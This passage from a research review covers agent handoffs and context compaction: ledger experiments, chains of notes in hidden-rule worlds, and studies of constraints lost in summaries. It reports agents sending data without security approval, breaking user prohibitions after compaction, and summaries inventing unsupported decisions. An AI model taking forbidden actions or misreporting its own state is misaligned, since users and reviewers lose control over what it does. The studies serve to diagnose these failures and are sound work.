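Anchan and Sen then measured the failure curve and the handoff tax on an actual ledger task, again with gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort. The ledgers contained deposits, withdrawals, fees and other transactions, each padded to about 400 tokens. Some transactions referred to an earlier one by its number alone. To reverse a deposit, for example, the agent had to find its amount, given three to twelve transactions earlier. A single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the divided system, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next agent.

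Across 17,000 single-agent steps, the failure rate rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with more than 36,000. The increase was far steeper than in the test with irrelevant prose, perhaps because here the agent needed its earlier context to do the work.

To measure the handoff tax, the researchers used a separate set of 100 ledgers. An agent completed twelve transactions, and the next five then ran twice, once in the same conversation and once from a note. Steps failed 5.2% of the time with the full history and 2.0% of the time with a medium-length note. The shorter context can explain the lower rate without the note containing more information. On the logarithmic scale, starting from the note lowered the total for the five transactions by 0.146, but according to the failure curve, the shorter context alone should have lowered it by 0.172. The difference of 0.026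 is the part of the handoff tax that comes from wrong transactions. Adding 0.010 for the one note in 100 that did not carry the balance forward correctly brings the tax to 0.036.

The model predicted from these measurements that dividing the work would begin to help at 10 transactions. The researchers then compared the two systems on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. A ledger counted as a success if every transaction except the fees was right and every note preserved the balance. They left out fees because a fee is a percentage of the balance, so one early mistake makes all the later fees wrong.

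| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Divided, predicted | Divided, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The divided system did better than the undivided one at all three lengths. It also did better when the only test was whether the final balance was right, by 64% to 49%, 18% to 4%, and 10% to 0%. Its predicted success rate was always within 9 percentage points of the actual rate. These results are good evidence that the benefit of resetting the context can outweigh what is lost in a handoff.

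The experiment gives much weaker evidence of where the crossover lies. The uncertainty range for the predicted crossover runs from 6 to 27 transactions, and the researchers tested nothing shorter than 20. The handoff tax is even less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, which includes both zero and a tax five times the estimate. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete, so the predictions were not fixed in advance.

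The comparison was not entirely equal either. Each step had the same token limit in both systems, but the notes did not count toward it. The divided system wrote about twice as much text as the single agent at 20 transactions and almost the same amount at 100. The single agent also hit the token limit more often, in 5.1% of its calls compared with 0.13% for the divided system. Excluding every ledger where this happened did not change which system performed better.

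The most important limitation is that the notes suited the task unusually well. They were meant to include the balance, every open hold on funds, and the last twelve transactions, and no reversal involved a transaction further back than that. The researchers knew in advance what later agents would need. Where later needs are harder to predict, the handoff tax could be much higher and the crossover much later.

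A model that handles long contexts better would also move the crossover later, and gpt-oss-20b is far weaker than the best models of late 2026. But stronger models can still gain from a well-chosen division of the work. Anchan and Sen cite an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which GPT-5 had to work out several investors' transactions from long price tables. A system designed by experts, with separate agents for each investor, raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. Frameworks that automatically set up a team gained at most 6.6 points on the same task.

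## What is lost when each summary is written from the last

In the ledger experiment, the researchers could give each agent a list of what to copy into its note, but an agent that is still working out how a system behaves has no such list. In experiments with chains of notes, part of what such agents learned never reached their successors. For the strongest models, most of that loss occurred because each agent wrote its note from the previous one.

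### Retelling a text along a chain

Earlier research used the telephone game, in which each player repeats a message to the next. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts along chains of 50 steps. At each step, a model saw only the previous text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. Texts that initially differed widely in toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty or length drifted towards the same levels, which the researchers call attractors. The pull towards these levels was strongest when models were told to continue the text, the loosest instruction, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's word choice more random, strengthened the pull for rephrasing and taking inspiration but not for continuing.

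Facts also drift over repeated passes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a £50,000 car. After 100 rounds through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had collided with it. Round trips through French distorted the facts much less. Adding more languages to each round made the facts disappear faster. In a French chain at near-zero temperature, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. Stricter prompts also preserved more of the facts.

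With newer models, how much is lost depends heavily on the instruction. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told Gemini 3 Flash to share "the important parts" of a short news article. About nine of the 26 details remained after 100 steps. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, and expressions of doubt were among the details lost early. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) instead told DeepSeek V4 Flash to reissue a complete brief containing twelve facts. After six steps, the model had kept at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five message formats, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model had kept between 61% and 82%.

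Those two studies differ in length and material as well as in their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by rerunning an older telephone-game study with and without the instruction to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The meaning drifted faster without that instruction.

All these experiments test the retelling of a text. The first agent starts with every fact, and no later agent has to use the message to complete a task. When agents hand off unfinished work, the sender may not yet have found the most important facts.

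### Worlds with hidden rules

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text-based games, called worlds. An agent reads a screen, replies with one to five short actions and reads the next screen. An attempt, called a life, lasts until the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or breaks a rule that ends the game. The agent is not told the rules or the goal, but a row of five marks shows its progress. The score of a life is the highest mark reached.

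One world shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The states of two lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) indicate how the agent must set the dials. The first button starts a timed operation. The second completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If three moves pass without a correct completion, the life ends. The screen shows none of these rules, so the agent has to infer them from how the lamps respond and when a life ends.

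Each life takes place in a new version of the world, with the same rules but a different layout and solution. A successor therefore needs to know the rules, and gains nothing from knowing its predecessor's route.

Each world also has a designer's note that states all the rules in at most 300 characters. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the note and in 0.6% without it. So a very short note can hold all the rules in a form an agent can use, but writing one takes some skill. Several designer's notes contained every rule but had to be reworded before the model could act on them.

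### A chain of notes against a single memory

Liu compared six conditions. The last four in the table each cover eight consecutive lives, and all present the same versions of a world in the same order.

| Condition | What the agent has when a life begins | What the writer of the next note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Oracle | The designer's note | No note |
| Relay | The last agent's note, up to 300 characters | That note and the life just played |
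| Compaction relay | The last agent's note, up to 300 characters | The same, plus the record of every earlier life |
| Record relay | The record of every earlier life | No note |
| Memory | Its own complete history, because one agent plays all eight lives | No note |

A new agent plays each life in the two conditions with notes and in record relay. The records contain the screens and actions but not the agents' reasoning.

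The handoff loss is the memory score minus the relay score, averaged over the last four lives, when the agents have had time to learn. It was positive for all six models, and none of the 95% intervals included zero.

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Handoff loss | Share of learning lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 26% |
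| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 | 39% |

Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding. The last column divides the handoff loss by what the memory agent gained over an agent with no information. GPT-6 Luna has the smallest loss in marks, but only because it had learned so little.

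For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the memory agent in its fourth life. For the other two, it did about as well as the memory agent at 2.5 and 3 lives. The chains were still improving at the end, so handing over through notes slowed learning but did not stop it.

### Splitting the loss into three parts

Relay differs from memory in three ways. A new agent takes over, the past shrinks to 300 characters, and each writer after the first works from a note and one life. The other two chains separate these differences. Let M, F, C and R be the scores in memory, record relay, compaction relay and relay. Then

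M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

M − F is the loss from changing the agent, since both conditions provide every earlier screen and action. F − C is the loss from compressing the whole record once, to 300 characters. C − R is the loss from repeated compression, because those two conditions differ only in what the writer can read.

On the ten worlds where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most, the scores were 4.24 for memory, 4.29 for record relay, 3.47 for compaction relay and 1.65 for relay. The loss is therefore 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 marks, and it splits into

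(4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Repeated compression accounts for 70% of the loss, a single compression accounts for most of the rest, and the change of agent accounts for almost none. Liu also ran all four chains on two other models, again on each model's ten worst worlds. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Part of the loss, in marks | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Terra |
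|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated compression | 1.82 (1.16 to 2.42) | 1.08 (0.40 to 1.84) | 0.81 (0.23 to 1.38) |
| One compression | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Change of agent | −0.05 (−0.57 to 0.53) | −0.49 (−1.00 to −0.01) | 0.30 (−0.25 to 0.84) |
| Total | 2.59 | 1.31 | 2.03 |

Liu reports that access to the record recovers 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra. The figure is this high partly because new agents with the full record did better than the original agent, which makes the total loss smaller. If only the losses from compression are counted, repetition accounts for 60%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, repetition makes up only 40% of the total loss, and a single compression accounts for slightly more. The claim that most of the loss comes from repeated compression therefore holds for the two stronger models but not for Terra.

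Choosing the ten worst worlds also tends to exaggerate the effect. Some worlds will have made the list partly because their relay chains were unlucky, and almost any new run on them would look like an improvement. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol avoid this problem because they cover all 56 worlds. Access to the record raised its score from 3.77 to 4.16, a gain of 0.39 marks (interval 0.15 to 0.64), which recovered 61% of the 0.64 marks lost. This is the study's best evidence that repeated compression matters. There is no similar check on how much of the loss comes from one compression and how much from the change of agent, because record relay covered only the worst worlds.

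### Observations that nobody can interpret yet

Liu's explanation is that agents write down only what they have worked out. A rule that takes several lives to discover starts as scattered observations that no single agent can make sense of. Agents therefore leave these observations out of their notes, and later agents can't combine them with their own.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A lamp can be off, dim, bright or blinking, and each state stands for one of four dial settings. In three different lives the lamp is dim, and the agents try settings 1, 2 and 3, which all fail. Together, the three records prove that a dim lamp means setting 4. A single failure rules out one of four possibilities, which gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits, of information, while all three together give the full 2 bits. The first agent has no reason to connect the lamp with the dial, so it may write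 only that setting 1 ends the game. If the note leaves out the lamp, nobody can use the failure to work out what the lamp means. The note is also misleading, because setting 1 is right when the lamp is in another state.

The data processing inequality implies part of this. *ConCise* (2026) applies it to summaries that a model repeatedly rewrites, and concludes that facts from early rounds fade with each rewrite. In Liu's worlds, a later life can reveal a lost fact again, which helps explain why the chains keep improving anyway.

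Passing on a belief instead of the evidence need not lose information. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, point out that if ideal learners pass on their complete belief, including how strongly the evidence supports each possibility, the chain reaches the same belief as one learner with all the evidence. They then simulated learners who could send only a limited number of bits. With a moderate limit, learning often levelled off after several generations, and with a tight one, later learners did worse than the first. A 300-character note full of conclusions conveys much less than a complete belief. However, the simulated learners only had to estimate how often three outcomes occur, and did not have to discover what kind of rule they were looking for.

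Liu also tested the notes by having a model read each one and answer a multiple-choice question about every rule of that world, with an option for rules the note did not cover. A second reader model gave the same judgement in 91% of cases. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of rules recorded correctly in the notes rose from 30% after the first life to 50% after the fifth and then stayed there. A rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. When the writer could read the full record, late notes on a set of mostly difficult worlds had 47% of the rules correct, compared with 24% for ordinary relay notes on the same worlds. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 54% and 40%.

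These grades fit the explanation, but they also suggest a second problem. In 89% of cases, a rule that one note stated correctly was still correct in the next note, which Liu takes as a sign that chains carry conclusions well. But losing 11% at every handoff adds up. When a note contains half the rules, the next one loses about 5.5% of all the rules and gains about 7%, so the losses nearly cancel the gains. That alone could explain why the notes stop improving at around 50%. A writer with the full record can combine old observations for the first time, but it can also restore a rule that an earlier agent understood and a later note dropped. The paper's title describes only the first of these, and the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from each.

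Longer notes helped a great deal. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with 300-character notes, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, with no further gain at 3,000. At 1,500 characters, a writer has room for conclusions and observations, including observations it can't explain. A writer with the full record scored 3.47 with only 300 characters and did no better with 1,500. Longer notes therefore help by making up for the missing record, not by giving the rules more space.

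Different instructions to the writer did much less. The table gives the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol on the same ten worlds.

| Change to the relay | Length of note | Score | Score with the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the inherited note | 300 | 1.98 | 1.65 |
| Keep a ledger of what is confirmed, ruled out and open | 300 | 1.57 | 1.65 |
| The same ledger | 600 | 1.95 | 2.48 |
| Mark what was verified and record what remains unexplained | 1,500 | 3.49 | 3.83 |
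| Let the writer read the full record | 300 | 3.47 | 1.65 |

An instruction cannot recover observations from lives the writer never saw. It could in principle preserve more of the current life, which was the purpose of the request to record unexplained observations. But a life contains dozens of moves, and the writer still has to guess which details will matter later. Liu reports results for this request only at 1,500 characters, where the plain note already did well, so they are little evidence of whether the request would help in a short note.

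### Stronger models lose on harder worlds

If the explanation is right, there should be no handoff loss in a world that an agent can work out in one life, because the note only has to contain the result. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol fit this. Its memory agent reached the goal within two lives in 13 worlds, where the average handoff loss was 0.03 marks. The average was 0.62 in the 20 worlds where it took three or four lives, and 1.01 in the remaining 23, where it took longer or never reached the goal.

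A model should also lose little in a world it cannot learn even with its whole history, since it has nothing to pass on. This is roughly what happened to the four weaker models in the "machine" worlds, where an agent has to infer what an indicator means from several configurations but sees only a few of them in one life. Even with memory, these models scored only 1.2 to 1.9 there, and they lost 0.2 to 0.7 marks in the relay, less than in easier kinds of world. The two strongest models lost little in most of the easier worlds but a lot in the machine worlds, 2.23 marks for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.20 for GPT-6 Astra.

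Liu concludes that a stronger model moves the loss to harder worlds rather than removing it. The pattern across worlds supports this, but on this fixed set the strongest model also lost the smallest share of what it had learned (19%). Testing whether that share would rise again on worlds the model can only just handle would require a harder set.

### Chains of people

Liu modelled the relay on an experiment with people. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) organised 80 people into ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple but unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, and left a message about each game for the next player. The message box already contained the previous player's message, which they could edit, extend or delete. Each player's pay depended partly on how well the next player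 did.

Later players completed more levels and needed fewer key presses per level. The researchers compared the chains with people from an earlier study who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, chains and individuals reached the same highest level on average, after about the same number of lives. Across games, the areas under the chains' and individuals' learning curves had a correlation of 0.87, which shows that the games individuals learned slowly were also slow for chains. The correlation would be just as high if the chains had done somewhat worse in every game, so the claim that people lost little rests mainly on the comparison of levels.

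Liu's chains of models did clearly worse than a single agent, but this doesn't show that people are better at handing over. Tessler's players met the same levels as their predecessors, so a message about a particular route could help, while Liu's agents always met a new version of the world. Tessler's players also had two lives before writing, and many of Liu's worlds take several lives to understand. The human messages could grow, and their median length rose from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth. Tessler and colleagues say that letting players build on the inherited text may have helped knowledge accumulate. Letting models do the same in Liu's study added only a third of a mark, but the 300-character limit left their notes little room to grow. People could play Liu's worlds through a graphical interface, which would allow a direct comparison.

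### Writing each summary from the full record

Liu recommends storing the raw record outside the agent's context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. If that is impossible, the next best choice is a longer note. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that most popular agents, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI, instead summarise the previous summary.

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact through such a series of rewrites. GPT-6 Luna kept a running summary of what it knew about a user, including a favourite skincare brand. The brand was at word 136 of 340 after session 8, and at word 1,164 of 1,255 by session 30. The next five rewrites all exceeded the word limit and lost between 159 and 630 words from the end, and the brand disappeared. A prohibition in the same place would have been lost too. The fact was understood and then dropped from a later summary, so this is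 a clear case of the second problem. With the old sessions on file, the next writer could restore it. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) explains that compaction is reversible if the raw record remains available and irreversible if a summary overwrites it.

The amount of reading grows quickly when every writer reads the full record. Over eight lives, writers who use only the last note and their own life read eight lives in total, while writers who use the full record read 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. For n lives the total is n(n + 1)/2, so doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the reading. Eventually the record also becomes too long for the writer's context window. Liu's experiment never reached that point, since the memory agent held all eight lives in a single conversation. For longer tasks, the writer would have to search the record or read it in parts, and Liu did not test how much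 of the benefit would remain.

When the record does fit, the successor could receive all of it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 4.29 on its worst worlds with the full record, compared with 3.47 with a note based on the same record. But the successor then keeps the whole record in context at every step of its work, which can raise its failure rate, while the writer of a note reads the record only once. The recommendation is therefore most useful for tasks long enough for context length to matter but short enough for one writer to read the whole record.

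Liu's experiment also supports a slightly weaker recommendation than the paper's. In compaction relay, the writer received the earlier records as well as the previous summary. The results show that adding the records helps, but not whether the writer should discard the previous summary, which might contain useful conclusions or pass on old mistakes.

Some rewrites do little damage. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) found that, in agents that analyse data, most models kept 92–100% of the values they had computed each time they rewrote their memory. These values were finished results, which are much easier to carry forward than half-understood observations. Even so, agents that tended to stop too early did 8 points worse on short tasks, where there was little to compress.

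A writer with access to the record can still add things that are not in it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 667 summaries by the compaction tool in OpenClaw, a widely used agent, and checked whether the decisions and open tasks in them had a source in the results of the agent's actions or in the previous summary. At the first compaction, when no earlier summary existed, 54.9% of these entries had no source. This is an upper bound, because the automated judge was strict. Only about a fifth of the unsupported entries reappeared in the next summary, yet every summary contained about four, so the model was mostly inventing new ones rather than copying old ones. Repeated summarising was therefore not the main source of these entries, and giving the writer the full record would probably not prevent them.

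The size of the handoff loss in ordinary work is unknown. Liu's worlds are small and artificial, and five of the six models come from OpenAI and the sixth from DeepSeek. Liu does not claim that the loss would be the same size in software engineering. An agent that takes over a coding task can also open the files its predecessor changed, so it depends less on the note than an agent in a world where every life starts afresh.

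## How requirements and prohibitions lose their force

The files a coding agent leaves for its successor show what it built, but rarely what the user told it to leave alone. A rule the user stated once reaches the successor only if the handoff note includes it. Even then, the note may present the rule as background information, which the successor reads and repeats without following.

### Mentioned or binding

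*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information the receiver can still find from information that still restricts what the receiver does. The weakened note in the migration example kept the information about finance but not the restriction.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call what a rule loses "operational force". A rule has operational force when it is available to the agent at the time of acting, it is tied to the agent's authority to act, someone can check the action against it, and a later reader can reconstruct why the action was allowed. In one of their examples, "do not delete outside auth" turns into "clean up irrelevant files" as it passes through an agent's memory.

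Sun and colleagues study a narrower case they call a blocker, which is a condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. In their main example, an agent has to send a redacted vendor summary outside the company before a deadline, but the summary contains non-public information and the security review has not approved it.

| Part of the blocker | The reviewer's finding | The note to the executor |
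|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send | Approval should not block the deadline |
| Unmet condition | Security review approval is missing | Approval is a formality that will follow later |
| Responsible authority | Security review | No one has to act before sending |
| Permitted fallback | Request approval | Send the summary |

The executor, the agent that acts on the note, acknowledges that approval is still missing but asks to send the summary anyway. A program searching the note for the words "security review approval" would find them.

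### An experiment with rewritten blockers

In each run of the experiment, or episode, a reviewer with the full policy identified the blocker, and a model then wrote a note under one of 14 conditions. An executor saw the note, the goal and a list of possible actions, but not the policy, and chose what to do. There were 1,296 episodes across six model configurations, counting the same model with and without extended reasoning as two. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in every episode, so any failure arose in the note or in the executor's response to it.

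Four conditions passed on the blocker directly. All 336 notes in those conditions preserved it, and no executor chose a forbidden action. The other conditions pushed the writer towards one of five kinds of rewriting. Compression shortens the finding. Convergence surrounds it with agreement or assurances that the risk is low. Plan assimilation puts a plan or deadline first, so the blocker looks like an adjustment to work already under way. Ownership deferral leaves the missing approval to a later agent. Precedent substitution brings in a similar past case.

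| Rewriting | Blockers disabled | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|---|
| Compression over several rounds ("multihop") | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compression that keeps the fields | 27.8% | 0.0% |
| Convergence, repeated assurance of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Convergence, appeal to consensus | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Plan before blocker | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Deadline before blocker | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Ownership deferral | 76.7% | 60.8% |
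| Precedent substitution | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Each "multihop" note came from a single model response that simulated all the stages, so the 97.2% cannot be compared directly with losses in a real relay between separate agents.

### Why the worst notes did not cause the most forbidden actions

Ownership deferral led to about four forbidden actions for every five disabled blockers, while multihop compression led to only one for every three. Part of the reason is that a blocker counts as disabled if the note turns it into a caveat or merely omits the fallback, and a note without the fallback can still stop an executor.

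The executor's behavior also depends on what remains in the note. Multihop compression removed the stop status from 86% of the notes but removed the fallback, a permitted alternative such as requesting approval, from only 54%. In the "restart state" condition, half the blockers were disabled, but every note kept the fallback and only 1.4% of executors chose a forbidden action.

Ownership deferral removes information and can also give the executor a reason to proceed. In the paper's illustration, an old memory note looks like authorisation, and the duty to check it passes to the executor without anyone being named as responsible. That executor may be less likely to hesitate than one that has only lost a warning.

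A smaller comparison tested compression methods on 48 episodes each. After a light summary, 25% of blockers were disabled, but no executor did anything forbidden, so a faulty note can go unnoticed if only outcomes are checked. With three harsher methods, every blocker was disabled, and the rate of forbidden actions ranged from 54.2% to 83.3%. Under the two methods with the highest rates, the writer was also told that the team agreed on delivery, so compression alone may not explain the increase.

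### Repairing the note or instructing the executor

Sun and colleagues then took 64 notes, most of them damaged, and ran each through two executor set-ups. Without repair, executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four parts restored, they recognised it in 99.2% and never chose a forbidden action. The repair also replaced the note's recommended action with the fallback, which presumably explains some of the improvement.

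A related test used newly written notes and restored one part at a time. Without a repair, the rate of forbidden actions was 81.2%. Restoring only the unmet condition, which told the executor that approval was missing, reduced the rate to 73.4%. Restoring only the fallback reduced it to 10.9%, and restoring only the stop status, which told the executor to stop, reduced it to zero. This is the clearest evidence in the study that mentioning a requirement is not enough to prevent forbidden actions.

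The alternative is to leave the note unchanged and tell the executor to check for authorisation. With the original 64 notes, the mildest version of this instruction cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, and three stricter versions cut them to zero. But 95.3% of the blockers in those notes were still disabled, so another agent that later reads the same note without the instruction to check faces the original risk.

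Restoring a blocker requires someone to know what it originally was, as the researchers did here. An authorisation check works without that knowledge but could stop legitimate work. This experiment cannot show how often that would happen, because every task contained a valid blocker, so an executor that always asked for approval would have scored perfectly.

### What these percentages do not measure

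The experiment measures how much damage a given rewriting can do, so its rates don't estimate how often blockers fail in ordinary work. The researchers induced the rewritings and told the executor to treat the note as authoritative and its caveats as non-blocking. An executor that followed these instructions was likely to proceed once a writer had turned a blocker into a caveat.

The instruction to trust the note is more realistic than it sounds. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs of agents working from compaction summaries, and in 29 of them the failing action carried out a specific entry in the summary. The developers of another agent, Hermes, put a notice before every summary instructing the agent to treat it as background, not as active instructions. That may prevent some errors, but it could also make the agent less likely to obey a genuine prohibition in the summary.

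Models also differed. Averaged over all conditions, including the controls, GPT-5.4-mini disabled 22.7% of blockers and never chose a forbidden action. DeepSeek V4 Pro with extended reasoning disabled 64.8% and chose a forbidden action in 58.3% of episodes. The scoring of the notes is fairly reliable. Five judge models that did not know how each note was produced found disabled blockers in 1.6% of the notes meant to preserve them and 90.4% of the others. They agreed much less with the original scoring on whether a note named the responsible authority.

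### Rules that disappear during long tasks

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined the summaries that agents write when they compact their own history, where nobody induces the rewriting. They used one coding tool, OpenCode, with several models and three sets of long tasks.

One set, ProgramBench, comes with rules against cheating. The agent receives a program it can run but not open, plus the documentation, and has to write a program that behaves the same way. It must not copy the original's code or binary into its submission or use the internet, and it must produce an original implementation. The first message states these three rules, and after compaction the agent has them only if its summary repeats them.

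On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, and nothing in the task restates a lost rule, so the agent cannot rediscover it, unlike an agent in Liu's games.

The averages combine models with very different results. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73. GPT-5.3-Codex also compacted most often, so it produced many of the late summaries, which may explain part of the rise from one missing rule to two. The counts appear reliable. A human annotator who checked 110 summaries mostly agreed with the judge model, and where they differed, the judge had usually scored the summary too generously.

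Task scores mostly did not reflect these losses. Salle and colleagues triggered compaction at six thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 averaged 15 compactions per run at the lowest threshold and two at the highest, but its scores and those of Opus 4.6 barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores were also roughly flat on ProgramBench, but on PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, it scored 0.38 with early compaction instead of about 0.60.

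The researchers then looked at 44 real sessions between users and coding agents, in which users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6 of 96 descriptions of what to build (6.2%), but 14 of 39 instructions on how to work (35.9%), such as pausing for review between phases. It lost limits on what the agent was allowed to touch at a similar rate (36.8%). The roughly sixfold difference between what to build and how to work is based on small counts, but a judge from another model family found the same overall pattern.

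Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover most of its progress by rereading its files, but not a rule such as "do not touch the payment code", because an untouched file looks the same whether or not a rule protects it. This explains why scores hold up after compaction, but not why the writer leaves out the rule. The researchers suggest that the writer selects what it needs in order to continue, such as which file is half finished. An agent can continue, wrongly, without knowing that the internet is off limits.

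Prohibitions may be especially likely to lose their force, even when the full history is still in the agent's context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares rules that require something with rules that forbid something. An agent that has to include a certain element in every reply is reminded of the rule by its own earlier replies, but an agent that has to avoid bullet points gets no such reminder. The paper attributes the fading of prohibitions mainly to competition from the growing context, but could not fully separate this from the effect of the examples set by the agent's earlier replies.

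### Whether lost rules lead to violations

A missing rule does harm only if it becomes relevant again and the agent then breaks it:

share of rules lost and then broken = share lost × share of those that come up again × share of those broken

In the real coding sessions, about 19% of the constraints were lost. Half of the lost ones came up again, and agents broke 29% of those (7 of 24), so about 3% of all constraints were lost and then broken. Agents also broke 19% of the constraints that the summary had kept and that came up again (26 of 137). The difference between 29% and 19% could easily be chance. Most violations were of rules still in the summary, so a complete summary would not have prevented them.

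The ProgramBench runs are no more conclusive. After a summary dropped a rule, agents broke it before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the summary kept it. But there were only 26 violations in total, and 10 of the 12 Opus 4.6 runs with a violation had already broken a rule before the first compaction. Salle and colleagues therefore do not claim that dropped rules cause violations.

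In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, had it work on other things until its history was compacted, and then sent it a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models complied with the request while the full history was in context, but after compaction they complied in 30% of episodes. Three judge models examined the summaries from 81 episodes. None of the 18 agents whose summary kept the rule broke it, but 40% of the other 63 did. The formula gives 0.78 × 1 × 0.40, or about 31%, with the middle term equal to 1 because every agent received a request that would break the rule.

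Chen's results differ so much from those of Salle and colleagues largely because Chen's agents always received a request that tested the rule, while many rules in a real session never come up again. Chen also set tight word limits on summaries. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break such norms even without instructions, so the rules most at risk are those an agent could not guess.

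Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, and concluded that the writer causes the failure. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. But the model acting on the summary matters too, since with the same DeepSeek summaries, Claude broke the rule in 33% of runs and DeepSeek in 93%. Each figure comes from only 15 runs.

### Where the 17% figure comes from

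Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' constraints survived compaction, but they cite an earlier study, *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which only about 17% did. Wang, Zhang and colleagues call such rules "side constraints". Removing a side constraint leaves the task's goal intact but changes which ways of reaching it are acceptable.

| | Wang and colleagues | Salle and colleagues, real sessions |
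|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 15 that the researchers wrote and planted | 269 that users stated themselves |
| Descriptions of what to build | Excluded by definition | 36% of the total |
| Position | First user message in a history of 100,000 or 220,000 tokens | Anywhere before the compaction |
| Writer of the summary | Three open models and GPT-5.4-mini | The models users ran in Claude Code |
| Standard for "kept" | The summary contains the constraint as an instruction | The summary states or clearly implies it |
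| Kept | 17% | 81% |

The 17% matches the plain average of 24 results, one for each of eight compaction methods in three settings, which range from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods write no summary. One keeps the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, so both had little chance of keeping a rule from the first message. Without them, the average is 23%. The open models average 9%, while GPT-5.4-mini averages 50%.

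Results differ just as much between settings. When the summary request included a heading for constraints, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in research tasks but 6.7% in long chats. Each of these chats combined many separate conversations (about 128 in the shorter version), so the rule came from a conversation that had ended long before. A summary writer might reasonably treat the rule as out of date, although the user had said it applied for the rest of the session.

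Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them, so artificial wording does not explain the whole loss. Even so, a model working from the summaries chose the permitted option about 80–86% of the time. The work recorded in the history was done while the rule was visible, so its results may have steered the model towards that option.

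The two studies disagree less than their headline figures suggest. Salle and colleagues' figure falls from 81% to about 64% if the comparison covers only instructions on how to work and limits on what to touch. On ProgramBench, where the rules come at the beginning as in Wang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3-Codex kept about 9% of them per summary and Opus 4.6 kept 83%. The survival rate depends on the model, the kind of rule and how long ago the user stated it, so neither 17% nor 81% applies generally.

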